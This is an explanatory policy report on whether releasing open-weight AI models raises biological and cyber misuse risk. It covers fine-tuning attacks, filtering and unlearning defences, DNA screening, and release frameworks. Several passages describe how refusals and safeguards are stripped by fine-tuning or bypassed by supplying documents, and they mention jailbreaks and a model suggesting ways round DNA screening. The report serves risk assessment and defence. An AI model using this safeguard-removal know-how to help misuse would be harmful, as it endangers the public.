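Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons, according to Bengio and colleagues. Models have improved since then. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, evaluated one before its release, and the model scored higher on a demanding virology test than any SecureBio had previously tested. That test consists of questions, though, so a high score may again overstate how much the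 model would help someone in a laboratory. Nobody seems to have repeated the laboratory trial with models from 2026.

The best open models have probably caught up with the ones in the trial, which were the best available in the summer of 2025. If so, the trial gives a rough idea of how much an open model from the first half of 2026 could help a novice once someone had removed its refusals. The trial probably understates what Kimi K3.1 Pro could do.

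Public testing of open models has focused on hacking. In July, UK AISI and CAISI published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities. There seems to be no detailed public study of the biological risk from Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Researchers know more about which models refuse. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested 52 open and closed models from ten developers on dangerous biology questions. Refusal rates ranged from below 10 per cent to almost 100 per cent, and no open model came close to the highest rate. But users can remove an open model's refusals, so what the model can do without them matters more.

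*The Safety Gap Toolkit* provides free software for measuring an open model's "safety gap", the difference between its dangerous abilities with safeguards intact and with them removed. The lack of a method is therefore not a good reason to leave the newest open models untested.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The most detailed public assessment of the biological risk from an open model is still the one OpenAI made before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions. The first is whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach what OpenAI calls "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in making known threats. The second is whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

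OpenAI fine-tuned its own model because testing only the version it planned to release would have been misleading. That version scored zero on one set of questions about making biological threats because it refused to answer. After further training, it scored higher than experts, who scored about 20 per cent.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI assumes an attacker who has expertise in machine learning and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but can't train a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero while preserving its general ability. It also trained the model on biology problems and on using a web browser, since earlier work had shown that browsing greatly improved scores on such problems.

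| Compared with | Result for the fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| o3 (closed, with refusals removed) | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests, worse on the other three |
| Kimi K2 (open) | About equal on practical laboratory knowledge |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 (open) | Slightly better at finding errors in laboratory procedures; 3 to 5 points better on SecureBio's tests |
| All three open models, including Qwen3 Thinking | Clearly better at troubleshooting; no clear difference on long written answers |
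| Human experts | Still worse at finding errors in laboratory procedures |

OpenAI had already judged that o3 was below High, and its safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss was too. The company also found that on most of the tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. It concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological capabilities of open models, and released the model.

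This comparison addresses the framework's fourth step much more fully than the 2023 event did, because it includes both closed and open alternatives to the model. But it measures differences in test scores, not expected harm, and nobody knows how many more people could make a weapon if a model scored four points higher on a virology test.

METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a confidentiality agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High. OpenAI told METR that it had fixed internal thresholds in advance, but did not share them. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most of the tests, but they can't check how close o3 was to the threshold for High. This matters because o3 had already beaten the experts on three of four biology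 tests.

METR also points out a case outside the scope of the review. A biology start-up might retrain the model extensively for legitimate research and then publish the improved weights. A criminal could download that version without the money or skill that OpenAI's imagined attacker needed.

OpenAI itself warned that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach High.

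### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Training a model to refuse harmful requests leaves its knowledge in the weights, where an attacker can recover it. A developer can instead remove documents on dangerous subjects from the training data, so that the model never learns what they contain. This safeguard doesn't depend on users' cooperation after release.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The models had the same design and 6.9 billion parameters, but some learned from filtered data and one from unfiltered data. The filtering worked in two stages:

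1. A program looked for words from a list of terms associated with dangerous biology. It passed more than 90 per cent of documents because they contained fewer than two of these terms.
2. A small language model examined the remaining documents and decided which to remove.

The process used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document the word list had caught, about 8 to 9 per cent of the total.

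To avoid working with dangerous information, O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on "proxy" knowledge, meaning related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. On the harder form of the test, the filtered models did no better than guessing. Filtering did not hurt their performance on unrelated subjects.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of relevant text for up to 10,000 steps (small adjustments of the weights). Attackers could typically undo earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much training as the best safeguards that developers add after a model is trained.

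In absolute terms, this is still a low barrier. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that those 10,000 steps cost about $200. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more, but they think good training material would be harder to get than computing power. The collection they drew on, which contains biology and other material along with tests, cost more than $200,000 to produce, and assembling truly dangerous material would take rarer expertise. It is also unknown how resistance changes with model size, and the largest open models have hundreds of times as many parameters as these.

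The greater weakness is that users can supply the missing information themselves. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. When they included each question's summary in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. An attacker could do the same by giving a model the right documents or connecting it to a search engine.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model would add little, because someone who can find a document can also read it. That is fair if finding the document is the hard part, but Gopal and colleagues argue that the hard part is understanding it. If so, a filtered model could still help a good deal.

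### Why filtering did little for gpt-oss

When training gpt-oss, OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half. It then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. With refusals removed from both, the models did about equally well on biology tests.

Halving the data is a much weaker measure than trying to remove a subject entirely. If a fact appears in ten documents and each has an even chance of removal, the chance that all ten are removed is 1 in 1,024, so the model will almost certainly still see the fact. OpenAI had also filtered the gpt-oss data for hazardous material, but its comparison with o4-mini was about the halving and does not show how effective those filters were.

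Casper and colleagues think differences in how the filtering was done may explain why some attempts work and others fail, but developers seldom publish enough details, such as how much data they removed, to compare the attempts. On present evidence, filtering works best when a developer removes a whole field of science. It works less well for narrow scientific topics, or for general tendencies such as rudeness or obeying harmful requests, which a model can learn without seeing any particular fact.

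Filtering is therefore more promising for biology than for hacking, where Moonshot's removal of cyberattack data reversed only a small part of the new model's gains. But a model that knows little virology is also less useful to people developing vaccines, and O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much data rather than too little.

Filtering may be weaker still in specialised biology models, which learn from genetic sequences instead of ordinary text. The developers of one such open model, Evo 2, left the genetic data of some viruses out of its training data. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* says that such filtering slows or deters attackers but does not block them, because they can fine-tune the model on public data. A general model that is good at programming could help someone who lacks the skills to fine-tune it alone, so the risk from one open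 model partly depends on what other models can do.

### Suppressing knowledge after training

Developers can also try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, which is called unlearning. Tamper-resistant training goes further and aims to make the model keep its safeguards when somebody fine-tunes it, for example by simulating attacks. Both methods cost far less than starting again with filtered data, so they appeal to developers who discover a problem late.

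Later training tends to hide knowledge without deleting it. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing when a harmful subject comes up. It suppressed the proxy knowledge about as well as filtering did until somebody changed the weights. Even fine-tuning on harmless encyclopaedia text quickly undid the suppression, whereas the filtered models still lacked the knowledge.

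Circuit breaking did better where filtering failed. Models with it had trouble answering even when the researchers gave them the document containing the answer.

| Safeguard | After further training on dangerous subjects | When the user supplies the information |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Holds up well | Fails |
| Circuit breaking | Fails fairly quickly | Holds up |
| Both together | Holds up well | Holds up, unless the attacker also fine-tunes the model |

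A developer who wants the best available protection should therefore use both defenses, although an attacker who fine-tunes the model and supplies documents can still get past them. O'Brien and colleagues did not test TAR, a prominent method of tamper-resistant training, because it was expensive and unreliable. Earlier researchers had found that it held up poorly against fine-tuning and damaged the model's general ability.

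The researchers tried to improve on filtering by teaching models false biology, but this had no clear benefit and often raised the models' test scores. They suspect that even false texts about biology helped the models guess the answers.

### DNA orders, ingredients and laboratories

Some of the most useful defences do not depend on the model. Many routes to a biological weapon require made-to-order DNA, which specialised companies sell to researchers. A company can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate reason for it. These checks work equally well whether the customer got advice from an open model, a closed one or a textbook.

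A buyer whom one company turns away can try another, so screening protects people only as well as the least careful supplier does. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, recommends that the United States require screening for all orders longer than 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA. Companies would also have to verify their customers and report those who failed the checks. A central system would look for suspicious patterns that no single company could see. Gopal and colleagues found that the altered Llama 2 also suggested ways to avoid screening, which is a reason to test such systems against attackers who have had this kind of advice.

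Laboratory work is a second chokepoint. NTI, a non-profit concerned with nuclear and biological threats, reports that automated laboratories that customers use remotely can carry out particular procedures but not the range of work a human researcher does. An attacker still needs laboratory skills for the rest. If these laboratories become more flexible, attackers will need less skill, but the laboratories' owners will be able to check customers and refuse suspicious work. The Belfer Center also proposes federal licences for sensitive laboratories.

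DNA screening does nothing against chemical weapons. The comparable place to intervene is the sale of ingredients, some of which governments restrict under an international treaty. Many of these chemicals have ordinary industrial uses, so a supplier has to assess the customer as well as the product.

Tse and colleagues include society's resilience among the four factors they use to set risk thresholds for open models. An open release becomes less dangerous if DNA companies screen all their orders and hospitals can detect an outbreak early.

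### Estimating a catastrophe that has not happened

Nobody has publicly traced a biological attack to an open model. A few years without incidents would be good evidence of low risk for fraud, but very weak evidence for a rare catastrophe. If the chance of an attack were 10 per cent a year, three years would pass without one 73 per cent of the time. If it were 1 per cent, the figure would be 97 per cent. Three years without an attack would therefore be likely at either level of risk, despite the tenfold difference.

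The cases that companies report are not a much better guide. Anthropic blocked scientists whose work could have supported biological weapons, which suggests that some people with relevant skills seek a model's help, but this doesn't show how many would have succeeded.

An analyst can instead estimate the number of attempts, the chance that each succeeds and the harm from each success separately, as for any other crime, and measure whichever of these can be measured. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without AI there is one attempt every ten years, 1 attempt in 1,000 succeeds, and each success kills a million people. The expected toll is then 100 deaths a year, although in nearly every year nobody dies. The laboratory trial can help estimate the chance of success, but only if success at a typical laboratory task is a fair guide to success at the whole project, which is a large assumption.

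| Effect of AI | Expected deaths per year | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 |
| Success 1.4 times as likely (the trial's estimate) | 140 | 40 |
| Success 2.62 times as likely (top of the trial's range) | 262 | 162 |
| Success 1.4 times as likely, and twice as many attempts | 280 | 180 |

Doubling the number of attempts adds more risk than moving to the top of the trial's range. Gopal and colleagues' point about ease and apparent feasibility could therefore matter more than how well a model teaches laboratory technique, but nobody has studied it. The number of attempts without AI is also a guess. If it were ten times as high, every figure in the table would be too.

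The added deaths are due to AI in general, not to openness alone. If half of the attackers could have got equally good help by jailbreaking a closed model, the open release would account for 20 of the 40 added deaths in the second row. Universal DNA screening that stopped nine attempts in ten would reduce the total from 140 to 14, preventing far more deaths than keeping the weights private would. With a much more capable model or weaker screening, keeping the weights private could prevent more deaths than screening.

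An estimate like this is too uncertain to use as a single number. The evidence up to December 2026 does not show how much open models add to the risk of biological weapons. The added risk was probably small for novices using mid-2025 models. There is too little evidence for even a rough estimate for people with laboratory training or for the newest open models.

People who accept that releasing a model openly has a large expected death toll can still disagree about whether to oppose the release. The LessWrong essay *when is it important that open weight models aren't released* considers models at this level of capability. It does not advocate releasing them, because the benefits are uncertain, but it says that people mainly worried about even larger dangers, such as human extinction, should not campaign against their release. Open models might reduce some of those dangers, such as loss of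 control of AI, by enough to outweigh the deaths. For more capable models, the essay says open release would probably do more harm than good.

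## How do developers and governments turn the comparison into a release decision?

A developer may know that publishing a model would add 75 invoice frauds a year. To decide whether to publish it, the developer also needs an estimate of what people would gain from the open model, a limit on how much added harm is acceptable, and some idea of how bad a mistake would be.

If the developer can express benefits and harms in the same units, the limit follows from simple arithmetic. Publishing is worthwhile on average when

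chance that the model is dangerous × harm if it is < benefit of openness

Suppose releasing a model openly is worth $100 million to society (the numbers here are invented). If a dangerous model would cause $400 million of fraud, release makes sense if the chance that the model is dangerous is below 25 per cent. If it would cause a $40 billion epidemic, the chance has to be below 0.25 per cent. Evidence that is good enough for one category of misuse can therefore be far too weak for another. The developer gets some of the benefit, in customers and reputation, while other people suffer most of the harm, so a developer that counts only its own gains and losses will release too readily.

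### The value of waiting

This arithmetic assumes the decision is final, but a developer who keeps a model closed can still release the weights later. Suppose a model will be useful for ten months before better ones replace it, and publishing the weights instead of only selling access would bring society an extra $10 million a month. There is a 20 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, in which case criminals with the weights would do $40 million of damage a month. On average, publishing at once brings $100 million of benefit and $80 million of harm, a net gain of $20 million.

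Now suppose a month of testing would show whether the model is dangerous. If it is harmless, the developer publishes it and society gets the remaining nine months of benefit, worth $90 million. If it is dangerous, the developer keeps it closed and society neither gains nor loses. Since the model has an 80 per cent chance of being harmless, waiting is worth $72 million on average.

| Choice | Average gain to society |
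|---|---|
| Never publish | $0 |
| Publish at once | $20 million |
| Wait a month and learn nothing | $18 million |
| Wait a month, with a test that catches half of dangerous models | $45 million |
| Wait a month, with a test that catches all of them | $72 million |
| Publish at once, if the developer could withdraw a dangerous model after a month | $74 million |

The last row shows that waiting is valuable because developers can't recall weights. If they could, it would be slightly better to publish first and find out afterwards whether the model is dangerous. As it is, even a test that caught only one dangerous model in twenty would just about justify the month's delay.

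The example leaves out false alarms, which would keep some harmless models closed. It also assumes that nobody else publishes a similar model during the delay. If a rival did, criminals would have most of what they wanted and the delay would achieve little. Defenders may also need the model during that month. A staged release is meant to address this by giving some people access before others.

### Four dimensions and one judgement

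Concordia AI and Z.ai published a procedure for release decisions in November 2026. It covers general-purpose open models close to the frontier (the most capable models of the time). Tse and colleagues adapted it from a broader framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which sets "red lines" (unacceptable outcomes) and "yellow lines" (early warnings that call for stronger safeguards). Many of that framework's safeguards work only if the developer can check users and monitor what they do, so Tse and colleagues had to rework it for models that anyone can download.

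They ask the assessor to consider four dimensions.

| Dimension | What it covers | What changes with open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people run the model, and under what rules and oversight | People can run it anywhere, with no oversight at all |
| Threat source | The people or failures that could set off the harm | Everyone from ordinary users to governments gets the model on the same day |
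| Enabling capability | What the model can do without its safeguards | The assessor has to include what a well-resourced outsider could add |
| Societal resilience | How well society can withstand the harm and recover | Defenders get the model too |

The first three dimensions determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth determines how much risk society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when the first amount exceeds the second. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable in two years if companies that make DNA have begun screening every order by then.

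This reasoning also explains why Tse and colleagues want lower capability thresholds for open models. Suppose 100 criminals want to use a closed model for an attack, and the developer's controls stop 90 of them (again, the numbers are invented). If the other 10 succeed half the time, there are 5 successful attacks. If all 100 used an open model, a success rate of only 5 per cent would lead to the same number. The open model's threshold would therefore be a tenth of the closed model's for the same amount of harm.

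The difference between the open and closed thresholds depends on how well the closed model's controls work. If they stopped only 50 of the 100 criminals, the open threshold would be half the closed one instead of a tenth. Tse and colleagues don't estimate how far apart the two thresholds should be.

### Green, yellow and red zones

The assessor then puts the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Condition | Action |
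|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from copies with the safeguards removed | Publish the weights with proper documentation, and follow the effects through whatever feedback is available |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take extra measures | Release in stages, admit only vetted researchers or approved users, or offer the model through an API while assessing the weights |
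| Red | The model crosses a red line in any area | Suspend or postpone the release and assess the model again |

Open and closed models differ most in the yellow zone. The developer of a closed model in this zone can add identity checks, filters and monitoring, and keep them for as long as the model is on sale. For an open model, these measures stop working once the weights are released. All the yellow options therefore delay releasing the weights to everyone. To move from yellow to full publication, a developer needs either new evidence that the risk is lower than it seemed or better defences in the outside world. More refusal training would not be enough, because people could remove it.

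A developer that discovers after publication that a model belongs in the red zone can only help others limit the damage, for instance by warning hosting platforms and software makers.

Tse and colleagues also base the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that surpasses them needs the most intensive testing and an outside audit, one that equals them needs standard tests, and one well below them needs only a light check. This approach works better for hacking than for sexual images, where small models far from the frontier already do a great deal of harm. The framework also does not cover most image models, even though the evidence of harm from openness is clearest for sexual images.

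### Two weeks with GLM-5.3

Tse and colleagues use Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 as their example of choosing a release channel. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks, citing the model's hacking ability. Selected security partners first tested it in controlled settings. Z.ai then widened access through an API and published the weights after finishing its safety tests and preparations.

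Z.ai also tried to use the model for defence. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the company opened a public ledger of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. According to Axios, Z.ai's models found the flaws, and the company offered to scan other open-source projects. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said that to his knowledge no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.ai, so Wagner is not neutral, but the precedent matters because Chinese companies publish most of the leading open models.

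The delay gave defenders a short head start. Software makers can fix some flaws in two weeks, but many of their customers will take longer to install the fixes. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for as long as they offer their most capable hacking models.

Z.ai also announced, before the tests were over, how long the delay would last. That is reasonable for planning, but a test can influence a decision only if some result would change it, and Z.ai does not appear to have said publicly what result would have made it withhold the weights. Tse and colleagues don't assign the model to a zone either. Their definition of full publication requires the risk to be acceptable even from copies with the safeguards removed. GLM-5.3's safeguards were cheap to remove, and its ability to take over programs was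 close to that of Claude Mythos Preview. Z.ai may have had good reasons for judging that risk acceptable, but the example would be more useful if it included those reasons.

### Whether holistic judgement gives a usable threshold

Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" of the four dimensions instead of a separate test for each. This makes sense because the dimensions affect one another. For example, a model that explains how to make a toxin is less dangerous if nobody can buy the ingredients.

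Two careful assessors could agree on every fact about a model and still put it in different zones, and the framework would give them no way to settle the disagreement. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, sometimes took over a small simulated company network in AISI's tests, without a jailbreak. Large software makers are repairing flaws at a record rate, but many small firms are slow to install the repairs. One assessor could emphasise the repairs and put the model in the yellow zone, while another could emphasise the small firms and put it in the red zone.

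Resilience also varies between countries. Tse and colleagues write that the threshold depends on the society that receives the model, but an open model reaches every society at once. If one country screens DNA orders and its neighbour doesn't, the developer can't publish the weights only in the first. The developer would have to set the threshold for the least prepared country, which might rule out almost any capable model, or accept that some countries will face more risk than they can absorb.

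The four dimensions therefore work well as a checklist but don't yet set a threshold for release. A developer could turn them into one by writing a stopping rule before testing. For example, it might promise not to publish the model if a fine-tuned copy completes more than two attacks in ten on a given practice network, unless an existing open model already performs equally well. Outsiders could then check whether the developer kept its promise.

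Fixed rules have their own weakness, because a developer can satisfy the rule and still miss the danger. Moonshot kept Kimi K3.1 Pro below the best open model on one test of exploiting flaws, yet the model turned out to be unusually good at attacking whole networks. A sensible compromise would be to let a numerical rule block a release automatically, but have assessors use their judgement on models that pass.

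### What Meta and Thinking Machines promise

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* comes closer to a stopping rule. It lists catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity, in chemical and biological weapons, and in loss of control over AI. Meta works out scenarios that could lead to each outcome and rates a model, before adding any safeguards, by how much it could contribute to them.

- A **moderate or lower** rating means the model could not contribute substantially to any scenario, and Meta can deploy it.
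- A **high** rating means that deploying the model could contribute substantially to a scenario. Meta can go ahead only after safeguards have brought the risk down to moderate.
- A **critical** rating means either that further development could itself contribute substantially, or that deployment could uniquely make a scenario possible and Meta can't reduce that risk. Meta then restricts access to the weights, and continues development only if catastrophic risks stay within acceptable levels.

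Meta applies these ratings to both open and closed releases. Few known safeguards still work after people download a model, so under this rule Meta would find it hard to publish an open model with a high rating unless it found safeguards that do.

Meta uses an unusual baseline. An outcome qualifies for its list only if people could not achieve it with existing tools other than general-purpose AI. Meta also evaluates comparable models for context, but under this criterion a danger doesn't drop off the list just because other open models already pose it. This keeps the baseline from rising with every release.

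Meta has also promised, in the current version of its framework, to publish a report with each major release and an update when a closed model becomes open. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues had criticised the company for publishing its latest models without a public assessment against the framework, which did not require one at the time. The new promise soon became relevant, as Meta published the weights of a model called Muse Glimmer on 10 August 2026 (eWeek, *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI*, 2026) and planned to open Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market (Fortune, *Meta brandishes open source AI models again*, 2026).

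Thinking Machines Lab, an American company led by Mira Murati, instead commits in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* to choosing "the most open option the evidence supports" at each step. A model might start with a few users, move to a monitored public service, and then to a service where customers can fine-tune it while the company keeps the weights. Publishing the weights is the last step and isn't automatic.

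Before publishing two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, Thinking Machines asked whether they would add material risk beyond existing open models. It ran its own tests, hired four outside organisations and fine-tuned copies to comply with harmful requests. These copies were no more dangerous than other open models, so it published both. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company published the larger model first and held back the smaller one until testing was complete. The company also considered whether its models might make existing dangerous capabilities easier to use, for instance because the models are easy to customise, which a comparison of top scores alone would not show.

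The three policies can lead to different decisions about the same model. Suppose a new model is exactly as good at hacking as the best open model, and both are good enough to cause serious financial losses.

| | Concordia AI and Z.ai | Meta | Thinking Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | The risk created against what society can absorb | A world without general-purpose AI | Open models already published |
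| What stops publication | A red line | A high or critical rating that safeguards can't reduce | Evidence of material added risk |
| Likely decision in this case | Depends on the assessor | Keep the weights closed | Publish |

Thinking Machines says its rule is incomplete. It hasn't yet decided what evidence should allow a model to move to the next stage or what should stop it, and it plans to publish those conditions later. The current rule suits a company whose models are behind the best. It would be much less help to the first company whose open model surpassed all the others, because that model would certainly add something and the company would have to decide how much was acceptable.

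OpenAI found that gpt-oss might slightly increase what open models could do in biology. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* reports that these results contributed to the company's decision to release the model.

Such testing is rare. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, argue that most evaluation methods were designed for closed models and miss the risks specific to open ones. They proposed "proportional evaluation" approaches for open models and checked 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026 against them. Only one family met the first four, and most met none. For most open models, then, the developer published the weights without producing, or at least without sharing, the evidence that any of these policies would require.

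### American advice

In the United States, marginal risk has shaped official advice more than law. In a July 2024 report, NTIA, the agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, recommended that the government monitor the risks of open models and not restrict open weights for the time being.

NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than with other technology such as search engines, and greater than with the open models already available. In the invoice example, a release added 600, 1,200 and 75 frauds against these three baselines, respectively. Because a risk has to meet all three conditions, the decision will usually depend on the smallest figure, which makes restrictions hard to justify. NTIA added that the existence of other unsafe models doesn't make it wise to release another.

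The report also acknowledged that, under its approach, evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after the dangerous model had been released, because researchers mostly study models that are already public. President Biden had ordered the report, and President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025.

In the same month, NIST published the second draft of its voluntary guidance on misuse. It advises developers to measure a model's added risk against the tools criminals already have. It also suggests leaving a "margin of safety" between the risk they estimate before release and the risk they anticipate in the real world, where attackers may keep finding new ways to misuse the model. The margin should be wider when the harm is more severe or the estimate is less certain. NIST also suggests offering a model through an API before publishing the weights. Unlike Meta's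 policy, the draft covers sexual images of children and of adults who have not consented.

By August 2026 the White House had a voluntary scheme for reviewing some closed frontier models for cyber risk. It did not cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The scheme therefore left out the models for which a review before release matters most. That month, Axios reported that the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. American developers could still publish weights in December, as Amazon did with Ergo.

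### European duties and Chinese guidance

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has placed binding duties on developers of general-purpose models. The Act excuses developers of open-source models from some of the paperwork, unless their models pose "systemic risk", meaning risk large enough to affect society as a whole. Developers of those models have to evaluate them, test them against attack, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. Someone who modifies an open model can take on a developer's duties if the changes significantly affect its abilities or risk.

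A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, explains how companies can comply. Özcan and colleagues note that the code emphasises safeguards before release and clear warnings to later users because open models are hard to monitor after release.

The EU decides which models need the most scrutiny mainly by the computing used to train them, rather than by comparing their risks. Chae and colleagues put the EU threshold at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and the threshold in a similar California transparency law at 10²⁶. Regulators can apply such a threshold before anyone has tested the model, but it is a poor measure of sudden gains in skill. Z.ai built GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 on the same base model, so they would probably fall on the same side of a computing threshold, even though only GLM-5.3 could take complete control of programs in Anthropic's tests.

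China's rules for public AI services, in force since 2023, apply to open and closed models but deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights. The country's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, addresses open models more directly in a guidance document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, whose version 3.0 appeared on 14 September 2026. Tse and colleagues report that the committee wants developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks and their responsibilities, and specify prohibited uses. They call the document version 2.0 in their text but cite version 3.0, so it is unclear whether these recommendations were new in September.

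### For and against restricting open models

People who favour restrictions argue that governments can't wait for proof of serious harm, because nobody can recall published weights. They also argue that governments can't rely on every developer to be careful, because one company can publish what another has judged too dangerous. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, told reporters that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He thinks attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a hospital can't change its methods in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

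SaferAI's own tests give this view some support. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks that SaferAI set it, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not finish its hacking test.

Opponents reply that restrictions would also take tools away from defenders. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that has stopped one attack can help to stop millions more, and his company used GLM-5.2 to respond to a break-in. Closed models aren't secure either. In xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request, although those companies can at least fix their models. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argues that a few companies should not control powerful AI. He has a commercial interest in this argument, but people with no stake in Meta share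 his concern.

The most practical objection to a national restriction is that it may prevent very little misuse. If the United States had banned new open models in November 2026, Amazon could not have published Ergo. Criminals would still have had the more capable Kimi K3.1 Pro, and American companies would have had to choose between a Chinese open model and a closed one. Like a release, a restriction should be judged against doing nothing, by how much harm it would prevent.

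By that test, a narrow rule looks much better than a general ban, which looks hard to defend. The rule would apply only to a model that, with its safeguards removed, was clearly better at something dangerous than any existing open model. Before publishing such a model, the developer would have to show the test results to an outside evaluator and give defenders time to prepare. Most releases would be unaffected, and the delay would fall on the first model to reach a new level of danger, where it can prevent the most harm. The rule would also need a limit on total risk, so that developers could not reach the same level through many small steps. And it would need China's participation, since Chinese companies publish the strongest open models.
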